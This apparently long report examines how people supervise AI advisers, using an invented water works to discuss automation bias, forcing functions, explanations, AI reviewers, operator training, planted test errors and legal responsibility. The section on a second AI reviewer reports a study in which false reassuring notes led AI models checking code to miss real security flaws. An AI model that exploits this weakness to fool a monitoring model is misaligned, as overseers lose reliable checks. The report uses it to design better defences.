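Forcing reduced the share of people who followed wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. But it didn't improve accuracy over all the questions, and people without AI still did much better where the AI was wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) points out that forcing also made people follow correct suggestions less often. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over a simple delay.

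People who decide before seeing an AI's advice may still abandon a correct answer once they see it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people rated defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low from witness statements. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of those who judged before seeing it, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. But after the first group saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answers, only 43.2% were right, which was not statistically significantly different from the other group's 34.2% at the same step.

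Only 25 of the 150 agreed with the wrong assessment at that step. Another 67 chose "medium", so the bad advice mostly made people unsure. This suggests that a person's first decision could serve as a check on the advice, as well as a draft to revise. At the water works, the software could store the operator's own dose and compare it with the adviser's. If the two differ by more than a set margin, the software could request an independent reading before accepting either.

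Forcing operators to reflect takes time. In the hypothetical shift, a 30-second delay on all 40 recommendations would add up to 20 minutes. Working out an answer first, at two minutes per recommendation, would take 80 minutes, or 28 if the operator did it only for the 14 marked ones. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they least liked and trusted, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy demanding mental work. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate the extra effort, while ordinary users usually abandon such systems.

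Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment with 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

The wording of the prompt may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained deliberate errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompts. The assumptions group missed the fewest errors, significantly fewer than the "what if" group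 but not significantly fewer than the group with no prompts. Doing both didn't help. But participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so operators' opinions are a poor guide to choosing prompts.

### Why explanations help only sometimes

An explanation seems a gentler way to make people think, because they can read the AI's reasoning and spot a flaw. Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered law-school admission questions. About 100 people did each version of each task, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were.

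On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. With the words behind the AI's answer highlighted, people were right 88% of the time, no better than with confidence alone. On the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, so they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

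Vasconcelos and colleagues got a different result with mazes. People had to pick the real exit out of four, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it suggested, which ran through a wall when the AI was wrong. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest (50 by 50 squares), people who saw it followed wrong answers less often. The same path written out as "left, up, right" didn't help. In a small follow-up, the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this followed a wrong answer.

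The two results are consistent if people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Checking whether a highlighted phrase reflects a whole beer review requires reading the review, which is the original task, but tracing a highlighted path through a large maze is far quicker than solving the maze. Under the rule, a good explanation lowers *c* or raises *d*, and one that does neither mainly makes the advice more persuasive. Raising the stakes also reduced over-reliance in another maze experiment, where the bonus per correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent.

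Every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible flaw, but wrong advice in real use may not. A language model can give a smooth explanation for a wrong dose. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations slightly improved people's overall use of advice but did not help them reject bad advice. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

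Showing operators the evidence behind a recommendation may prevent over-reliance better than explaining it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may simply look for evidence more often. Still, a graph of both river meters beside the recommended dose would let an operator see within seconds if the meters disagreed, which a paragraph about "deteriorating raw-water conditions" would not.

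Giving less explanation is another option. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions in two experiments, one with 264 people finding shortest paths and one with 210 correcting text. But *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions protected people less than complete ones, though more than no explanation. We would expect this when a complete solution is easy to verify, because checking it takes little effort.

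### Confidence, alternatives and silence

An operator can read a confidence figure quickly and use it to decide which answers to check. In the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues split the AI's 50 answers at its median confidence. The less confident half contained seven of the eight errors, so someone who checked only that half would have come across nearly all of them.

The confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's scores before using them. With calibrated confidence, *p* is one minus the confidence. At 98% confidence, a three-minute check at the invented works is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds about 214 minutes. At 80%, the threshold falls to about 21 minutes. The eighth error is the dangerous one because the AI was confident and wrong. Displaying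 the confidence also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. In the meal experiment, warning people that the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

An AI adviser can present two answers instead of one, or the evidence for and against an answer. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the words that supported each of the two likeliest answers. This seemed to make people agree less with wrong answers, but it also lost some of the benefit when the AI was right. They then showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed less often with the uncertain answers, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Ziadeh and Knoche also report mixed results from showing users evidence against a recommendation. In some studies users felt better informed and spent longer on the decision, and in others it only added to their workload. These mixed results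 are another reason to keep the format for rare decisions such as changing the water source.

The adviser can also withhold its recommendation, and its operating limits require this outside its tested range. Nobody can quantify *p* there, yet a recommendation would still influence the operator. The case for withholding advice rests on this reasoning because direct experiments are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), which uses calibrated confidence to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. But a model's confidence can be high even in unfamiliar conditions, so the software should compare the river's readings directly with the tested limits.

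A system that stays silent when the river is above its tested range leaves the operator without help when conditions are worst, and its silence could look like approval. The screen should therefore display something like "No recommendation: river above tested range" and keep showing the readings. Ziadeh and Knoche note that experts in a field rely less on explanations of single recommendations and more on knowing how a model works overall, so operators may find a plain statement of the model's limits more useful than further reasons for a recommendation.

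### A second opinion from another AI

Software can do some of the checking. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) describes a system that tests AI-generated strategies in a digital twin, a simulation of the real installation, before a person adopts them. Most tests took about two minutes, and two strategies were rejected because the simulation showed they would process too little. But the system mistranslated one request before it reached the simulator, and a plan can work in simulation even if it isn't what the person asked for.

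A second AI that reviews each recommendation is a more general check, but its value depends on whether its errors are independent of the first AI's. Suppose the invented water works adds a reviewer that, like the adviser, is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If the reviewer instead approves 60% of the adviser's wrong recommendations because it makes the same mistakes, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% of cases, even though the reviewer's overall error rate is still 5%.

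| Per shift of 40 recommendations (invented figures) | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations on which the two disagree | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Wrong recommendations the reviewer flags, out of 2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Wrong recommendations that both approve | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Chance that a jointly approved recommendation is wrong | 0.3% | 3.1% |

If the two systems err independently, an operator who checks only their disagreements spends about 11 minutes instead of two hours and looks at nearly every error. If the systems often make the same errors, the operator looks at fewer than half of the errors. Systems that share errors might still look better to a manager because they disagree less.

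Two systems are likely to make the same errors when they share a model, training data or a sensor. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model checking its own output can't detect errors it makes consistently. *Cascaded Language Models* found that checking by a larger model generally gave better value than letting the small model check itself, though on medical questions it brought no clear benefit for its cost.

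An AI reviewer may also defer to what it is told. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI models code to examine for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, and these false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Having them verify each note separately, and then showing them which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

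Although code differs from a water works, the remedy is easy to copy. The reviewer should receive the raw readings and reach its own answer before it sees the adviser's. It should then test each of the adviser's claims separately, especially reassuring ones such as "chlorine sensor normal". Before relying on the reviewer, engineers can test it on wrong recommendations from the plant's own records. If it flags 19 out of 20, it is close to the independent case in the table; if it flags only 8, it matches the shared case.

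When the two systems disagree about chlorine, the operator should take a hand sample, not ask a third AI that reads the same sensor.

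## Training and testing operators

An operator has to know the process well to judge a hand sample or work out a dose before seeing the adviser's answer. As Bainbridge argued, automation leaves people the hard tasks while taking away the everyday practice that prepared them for those tasks. Research on pilots and doctors gives some idea of which skills fade, but not how quickly.

### What airline pilots forget

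In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that pilots who had not flown for four months could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. Airline pilots today fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator.

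The 16 pilots' hand-flying was slightly rusty. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left the assigned course in only 1 of 48 assignments and strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 7 of 48.

The pilots had more trouble when they navigated without the flight computer. Seven were wrong about where a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the flight without a significant navigation error. Nearly all could still operate the older radio equipment, so their difficulty was keeping track of where they were and what came next.

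The researchers also switched off the warnings for failed instruments and introduced faults. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but the five who didn't compare it with the working altimeters left their assigned altitude. When the researchers blocked the airspeed sensors, much as ice did on Air France 447, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off four or more times.

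These results show weak skills, but they don't prove that automation weakened them. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier or compared them with pilots who flew with less automation. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and suggest that these pilots had stopped following what the automation was doing. But some people may find it harder to concentrate with or without automation. The co-pilot in the simulator also had instructions not to point out mistakes. A real co-pilot would point them out, but an operator working alone on a night shift has nobody to do so.

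If the pattern holds in control rooms, operators who switch pumps by hand twice a shift are mostly practicing a skill they would keep anyway. They need more practice at working out a dose or tracing a leak from the flow readings.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

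The comparison covers only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The drop is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other things also changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that heavier workloads could explain the drop. Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might simply have changed their habits. Patients were slightly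 younger in the second period, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex.

In the second period, doctors who had AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. This is hard to explain by skill loss alone, because in randomised trials detection had been about 8 percentage points higher with AI. Something may therefore have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overstated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI.

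*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Norway, found no lasting drop in the share of colonoscopies in which doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
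| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the result makes a drop as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a smaller drop is still possible. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 months between the first and last phases to improve for other reasons, which could hide a drop.

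Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and any effect may fade once the AI is gone. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a centre in Japan that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years, and unaided detection there did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

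This evidence makes skill loss from AI plausible but does not prove it. A plant can check for skill loss among its own operators by testing them before it installs the AI adviser and retesting them every year without it. Without the first test, the plant can't tell later whether a weak operator has lost a skill or never had it.

### What to practise

Training should start with how the automation fails. Trainees should learn which instruments the adviser uses, what a jammed or drifting sensor looks like on the screen, and what the adviser recommends when it relies on that sensor. Showing trainees a system that works perfectly may do harm. Hua and colleagues report that people who try level 3 cars come to trust them more. Carmakers welcome that trust, but it is not enough for operators whose job is to catch errors.

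Practice on rare events has to vary, because operators who rehearse the same stuck valve every year learn to handle only that fault. Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the simulated failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar faults.

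A takeover drill should begin without warning and continue until the operator has handed control back, while a trainer times each stage. In some drills the adviser's diagnosis should be wrong, and in others the alarm should be false, so that acting quickly isn't always right. The plant then uses the slower times in its time budget.

For the invented water works, a programme might look like this. The frequencies and durations are also invented.

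| Practice | How often | What the trainer records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work out a coagulant dose with the adviser hidden | Once a shift | The dose, the reason and how the filters responded |
| Find an unfamiliar fault from the readings, in a simulator | 1 hour a month | Time to the right diagnosis, and which instruments the operator checked |
| Complete takeover, in a simulator | 2 hours a quarter | Time for each stage, including the hand-back |
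| Run one treatment stage by hand, with a second person present and automatic limits active | 2 hours a quarter | Corrections the second person had to make |

A small plant can't afford a full copy of its control room, but Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that simulators on an ordinary computer can maintain thinking skills, which seem to be the ones that fade.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

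Trainers can tell people that an AI adviser makes mistakes, or let them experience some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the two approaches in a simulated spacecraft life-support system, where an automated aid detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. All the trainees heard that the aid could fail, but only half received false diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but they did not look more closely at the system when the aid reported no fault.

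In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) then tested the opposite kind of failure, missed faults, with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and none for the rest. In the test, the aid diagnosed most faults correctly but missed two and misdiagnosed the last fault.

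| Error in the test | Warned only | Had seen the aid miss faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The first group learned from a single missed fault what they had not learned from the warning, since they did nearly as well as the others the second time. But seeing the aid miss faults did not help the students catch a false diagnosis. They seem to have judged the aid's alarm and its diagnosis separately, and lost confidence only in the part they had seen fail.

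Trainees therefore need to see both kinds of failure. At the invented water works, the adviser could recommend a wrong dose in one exercise and give no warning in another while a filter slowly lets dirt through.

The groups were small and were tested immediately after the training, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last for months. Checking wasn't always enough either, since a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. They needed to understand the process better rather than be more suspicious. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. Exposing operators to failures in training is still worth the time, but a plant has to test whether it worked.

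### Two rates instead of one

Two rates describe how well an operator supervises an adviser:

- the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects
- the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts

A manager needs both the share of wrong recommendations an operator rejects and the share of correct ones the operator accepts, because anyone can get a perfect score on the first by rejecting everything or on the second by accepting everything. The overall share of right decisions can't replace these two rates. At the invented water works, where 5% of recommendations are wrong, it equals 0.05 times the first rate plus 0.95 times the second, if rejecting good advice always leads to a worse decision. An operator who accepts everything would therefore score 95% without catching a single error.

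| Operator (invented figures) | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice accepted | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Careful | 60% | 96% | 94% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 85% | 85% |

The operator who accepts everything slightly outscores the careful one, who catches most of the errors.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, analyse this problem for tests in which job candidates may use AI. Their "AI floor" is the score a person can get by passing on the AI's answer. If the floor is *c* and a person's chance of success is *P*, a question reveals 1 − *c*/*P* times as much about that person as it would if copying the AI never worked. For an operator who is right 97% of the time, with a floor of 95%, this factor is about 0.02, so an ordinary recommendation reveals about a fiftieth as much about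 the operator.

Peh and colleagues also recommend signal detection theory for checking tasks, because it separates skill from suspicion. Its usual measure, *d*′, converts two percentages into positions on a bell curve and subtracts them:

*d*′ = *z*(wrong advice rejected) − *z*(right advice rejected)

The careful operator scores 0.25 − (−1.75) = 2.0, and the suspicious one scores 0.84 − (−1.04) = 1.9. The suspicious operator catches more errors because they reject more advice overall, not because they are better at telling good advice from bad.

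### Planted errors

A manager can use the log to measure how often an operator accepts right recommendations, because there are plenty of them. Measuring how often the operator catches wrong ones is harder, because they are rare and nobody may ever discover which ones they were. The manager can get around this by planting recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the operator catches.

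Weapons rarely turn up in luggage, so airports have for years tested screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener it was a test. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

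A screener who overlooks a fictional gun endangers nobody, because there is no gun in the bag. But a planted dose could end up in the water. At the invented works, these rules would prevent that:

1. The software changes only the recommendation. It never alters a reading or silences an alarm, since that could hide a real fault.
2. The dosing controller discards the first dose entered while a planted recommendation is on the screen. The software may display the recommendation only after the controller has confirmed that this block is active.
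3. The screen reveals the test as soon as the operator accepts, rejects or asks for a further check. They can then enter the dose they actually want, and don't spend 15 minutes sampling water for nothing.
4. The software plants errors only when the plant is calm, and withdraws them if an alarm sounds.
5. Wrong advice about chlorine or the water source appears only in the simulator. So do tests in which the adviser fails to mention a problem.

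Operators should know that planted errors exist, but not when they will appear. The log must label these errors, or engineers will count them as real mistakes by the adviser.

A test with absurd errors, such as a tenfold dose, measures very little because anyone would notice them. A dose 15% too high is closer to what a faulty meter produces. For airports, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends using a large library of images that represent the real threats and allowing for how difficult each one is to see. A water company could build its library from the adviser's past mistakes. Even then, operators may catch more planted errors than real ones if they tend to miss the same problems as the adviser.

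Planting errors also changes the detection rate it is used to measure. At the invented works, one planted error every three shifts would raise the share of wrong advice from 5% to about 5.8%, and each one gives the operator feedback they would otherwise never get. This helps operators stay vigilant, but the measured detection rate may not hold if the planting stops.

### How many planted errors are enough

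Suppose an operator catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. The true rate could be quite different, because 20 is a small sample. For a share *p* out of *n* tests, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs between

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Errors caught | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
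| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

If the AI makes two real errors per shift, an operator at the top of the first interval would let through about 0.4 per shift, and one at the bottom about 1.2. A manager who ranks this operator below a colleague who caught 16 of 20 is probably ranking them by luck. Even an operator with a perfect score could be missing almost one error in six.

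If five operators share the shifts at the invented works, each would see about four planted errors a month and need five months to reach 20. Hofer and Schwaninger likewise advise combining data until the sample is large enough to judge an individual. Combining all five operators' results gives 100 in those five months, enough to judge whether supervision works in general, but the average could hide one operator who catches almost nothing.

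### Warning signs in the logs

Between tests, the ordinary log may show signs that supervision has lapsed. Each sign below also has an innocent explanation, so a manager should investigate before drawing a conclusion.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator approves recommendations in less time than it takes to read them | They had been watching the trend and had already decided | Which screens they opened in the minutes before |
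| Nobody has overridden the adviser for weeks | The river has been calm and the adviser has made few mistakes | A sample of the accepted recommendations, reviewed by an engineer |
| Only one person ever overrides it | That person works the difficult shifts or knows the plant best | Override rates under similar conditions, and whether the others feel free to disagree |
| Every entry gives the same reason | The form offers only a few choices | The form |

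The second sign, a month without an override, is unlikely if the operator is still checking and the adviser is no better than before. An operator at the invented works who does 12 shifts a month sees about 24 wrong recommendations. Someone who rejected only a fifth of them would have about a 1 in 200 chance of rejecting none in a month. So either the adviser has improved or the operator has mostly stopped checking.

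### What the organisation has to provide

Practice takes time that a single operator on shift doesn't have. Not counting the dose that operators work out once a shift, the invented programme takes each operator 28 hours a year. For five operators, the total is 140 hours, or nearly 12 shifts for which the company must pay someone else to be at the works. If the company approves the programme but not the extra staff, operators will fit drills in between alarms or sign for drills they haven't done.

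Planted errors can also help settle staffing questions. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from Basel, the European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over a session. If operators at a water works caught far fewer planted errors in the last three hours of a shift than in the first three, the manager would have a strong argument for shorter shifts.

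*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), which lists 165 design requirements, covers organisational practices and staff well-being because both can affect whether people detect an AI's errors. One such practice is how managers react to an override. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, observes that an expert who might have to defend overruling an AI could find it less risky to agree with it. Many companies would unintentionally reinforce this by requiring a written justification for each override but none for an acceptance. Asking for a one-line reason in both cases removes that difference. Reviews should also cover accepted recommendations, so that operators don't attract attention only when they disagree.

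An operator who overrides good advice for a sensible reason should face no penalty, even if the filters clog as a result. This does not apply to someone who rejects advice at random, and the recorded reasons are usually enough to distinguish the two.

Managers will be tempted to turn the catch rate into a target. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, describes a cultural risk in which an organisation concentrates on a narrow public measure that doesn't represent real safety. If operators earned a bonus for catching planted errors, they would soon learn to tell them from real ones, or warn each other about them. An operator with a low score should first get more practice and a second round of tests. If they still miss most of the errors, the company should take them off solo shifts.

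## Who is responsible when something goes wrong

Taking an operator off solo shifts for missing planted errors assumes that the misses are the operator's responsibility. But "responsibility" has several meanings, and after a real failure a different person or company may be responsible in each sense.

### Four senses of responsibility

- Having the task means being the one who is supposed to do it.
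- Being answerable means having to explain what happened and put it right.
- Being legally liable means that the law can make someone pay compensation or a fine, or go to prison.
- Being morally to blame means deserving criticism for what one did or failed to do.

One night at the invented water works, with invented people and times, shows how all four differ. At 01:00 the chlorine sensor jams at a healthy reading while the real level starts to fall. The AI adviser, which reads that sensor, recommends keeping the dose unchanged. At 03:40 a valve sticks, and the operator spends over an hour outside closing it by hand. This delays the 04:00 hand sample until 05:10, when it shows far too little chlorine. The company tells the town to boil its water, but several people have already fallen ill.

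The operator's task was to take the sample. The process engineer is answerable because the duty table names that person for dosing. The water company is probably liable to its customers, though it may recover some of the money from the sensor's maker. Most of the blame belongs to the operations director, who had read two warnings that one person could not both handle a fault at night and sample on time, but had refused to pay for a second person.

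Now suppose there was no stuck valve and the operator missed the sample because they were watching a film. Much of the blame moves to the operator, but who had the task, who must answer for the outcome and the company's liability do not change. An incident report could truthfully state in either case that "the operator was responsible for the 04:00 sample", and many readers would think it was blaming the operator both times.

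### Who answers for a level 3 car

The law is most developed for driving, where several countries have had to decide whether drivers are responsible when something goes wrong while they are legally allowed to look away from the road.

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, a person who switches on the automated system still counts as the driver, but may turn away from the traffic while staying alert enough to respond. The driver must take over "without undue delay" when the system prompts them or, even without a prompt, when it is obvious that the car has left the conditions it was designed for. The act sets no limit in seconds. In German civil law, "undue" delay means delay that is the person's own fault, so a driver who needs eight seconds to understand the scene hasn't necessarily broken the rule.

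Compensation in Germany depends much less on those seconds. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to victims whether or not anyone was at fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The driver is liable too, unless they can show they were not at fault. The insurer can then seek repayment from the manufacturer if the system was defective.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driving seat a new legal status, "user-in-charge". While an authorised system is driving, that person is immune from criminal prosecution for how the car drives, including speeding and dangerous driving. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator instead. The user is still responsible for duties other than driving, such as having insurance.

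When the car requests a takeover, the immunity lasts until the user takes control or a set transition period ends, whichever comes first. The car must keep driving itself safely during that period. A user who sleeps through the request could therefore face charges over what the car does after the period ends. Victims claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 act. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole framework working in the second half of 2027.

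China has so far regulated automated driving through ministry rules and pilot schemes. A draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the national legislature on 25 August 2026, would put automated driving into statute for the first time. According to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for any traffic violation that happens while the automated driving function is active. The ordinary rules for drivers would apply when the function is off or the car has only driver assistance.

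吴 (2026) explains in *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* that, under the proposed amendment to the road traffic safety law, a company that thinks its system had nothing to do with a violation would have to prove it. The police could retrieve the car's data after a crash, and the car would need compulsory insurance.

The draft does not appear to have passed. NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature, expected in *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) that the draft would need three reviews, and August's was the first. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026), which covers the early November session, does not name the draft.

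The draft traffic law has no clear rule for the moment when the human takes over from the system, according to Zheng Fei, a law professor quoted in 第一财经's *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026). If the danger builds up while the system is driving and the crash comes just after the human takes the wheel, it is hard to determine who was responsible. Zheng adds that the draft mostly deals with administrative penalties for violations and leaves compensation, product liability and criminal charges to other rules. Zhang Li, another professor in the article, thinks it is too early for a traffic law to settle compensation, but criticises the draft for placing duties on companies and hardly any on users.

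A simple example with invented figures shows how much the three laws differ. Suppose a car asks its driver to take over within 10 seconds. In the sixth second, while the system is still driving and the driver is putting down a phone, the car hits a motorcycle.

| Law | Crash in the sixth second | Crash in the twelfth second, driver has not responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | The keeper is liable to the victim. The driver is too, unless they show they did not delay unduly | The same, but the driver has a much harder case to make |
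| UK | The user is immune from driving offences; the insurer pays the victim | The immunity has ended; the insurer still pays the victim |
| China (draft) | The manufacturer or importer answers for any violation | Probably the same, if the function is still active |

If the driver had grabbed the wheel in the fifth second, before understanding the scene, the Chinese draft would seem to treat them as an ordinary driver one second later. Perversely, a driver who did nothing would be in a safer legal position. The draft could also give manufacturers a reason to have their systems switch off just before a crash. 武 (2026) reports in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任* that the industry is already worried about this.

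The UK rule handles those seconds best, because the driver knows in advance when the immunity ends. But it is fair only if the period is long enough, and even 10 seconds may be too short after an absorbing task.

The new United Nations regulations on automated driving leave questions of responsibility to national law. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. It also warns against underestimating the demands on people who have to supervise such systems. Control rooms should take this warning seriously because their operators have no immunity from liability.

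### The EU's rules on human oversight

No country has a "user-in-charge" for water works. The closest to a general law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which puts duties on the company that supplies a high-risk AI system and on the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include those used as safety components in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that recommends chlorine doses would probably qualify, while one that only suggests cheaper pump schedules probably would not. Cars and aircraft have their own approval systems, so the Act's oversight duties don't apply to them directly.

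Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on.

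Article 14 names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law, but awareness does little to prevent the bias. The students in Skitka's experiment knew the aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A supplier that meets Article 14 with a warning on the login screen will have done little to help an operator on a night shift.

Article 26 is more useful to an operator because it binds the "deployer", which at the water works is the company. The company must:

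- follow the supplier's instructions for use
- give oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it, and support them
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it seems to present a serious risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

If the company gives oversight to someone without the authority to reject a recommendation, the company, not that person, has broken the rule. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the maximum is lower for small firms.

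These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments agreed that year, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including water supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts.

The Act also doesn't determine who compensates someone who falls ill. National law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive govern that, and the directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so the maker of a defective AI adviser can be liable for the injuries it causes. It also lets courts order the maker to disclose evidence, which helps victims who can't explain on their own what went wrong inside a model.

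### Nuclear plants keep it simple

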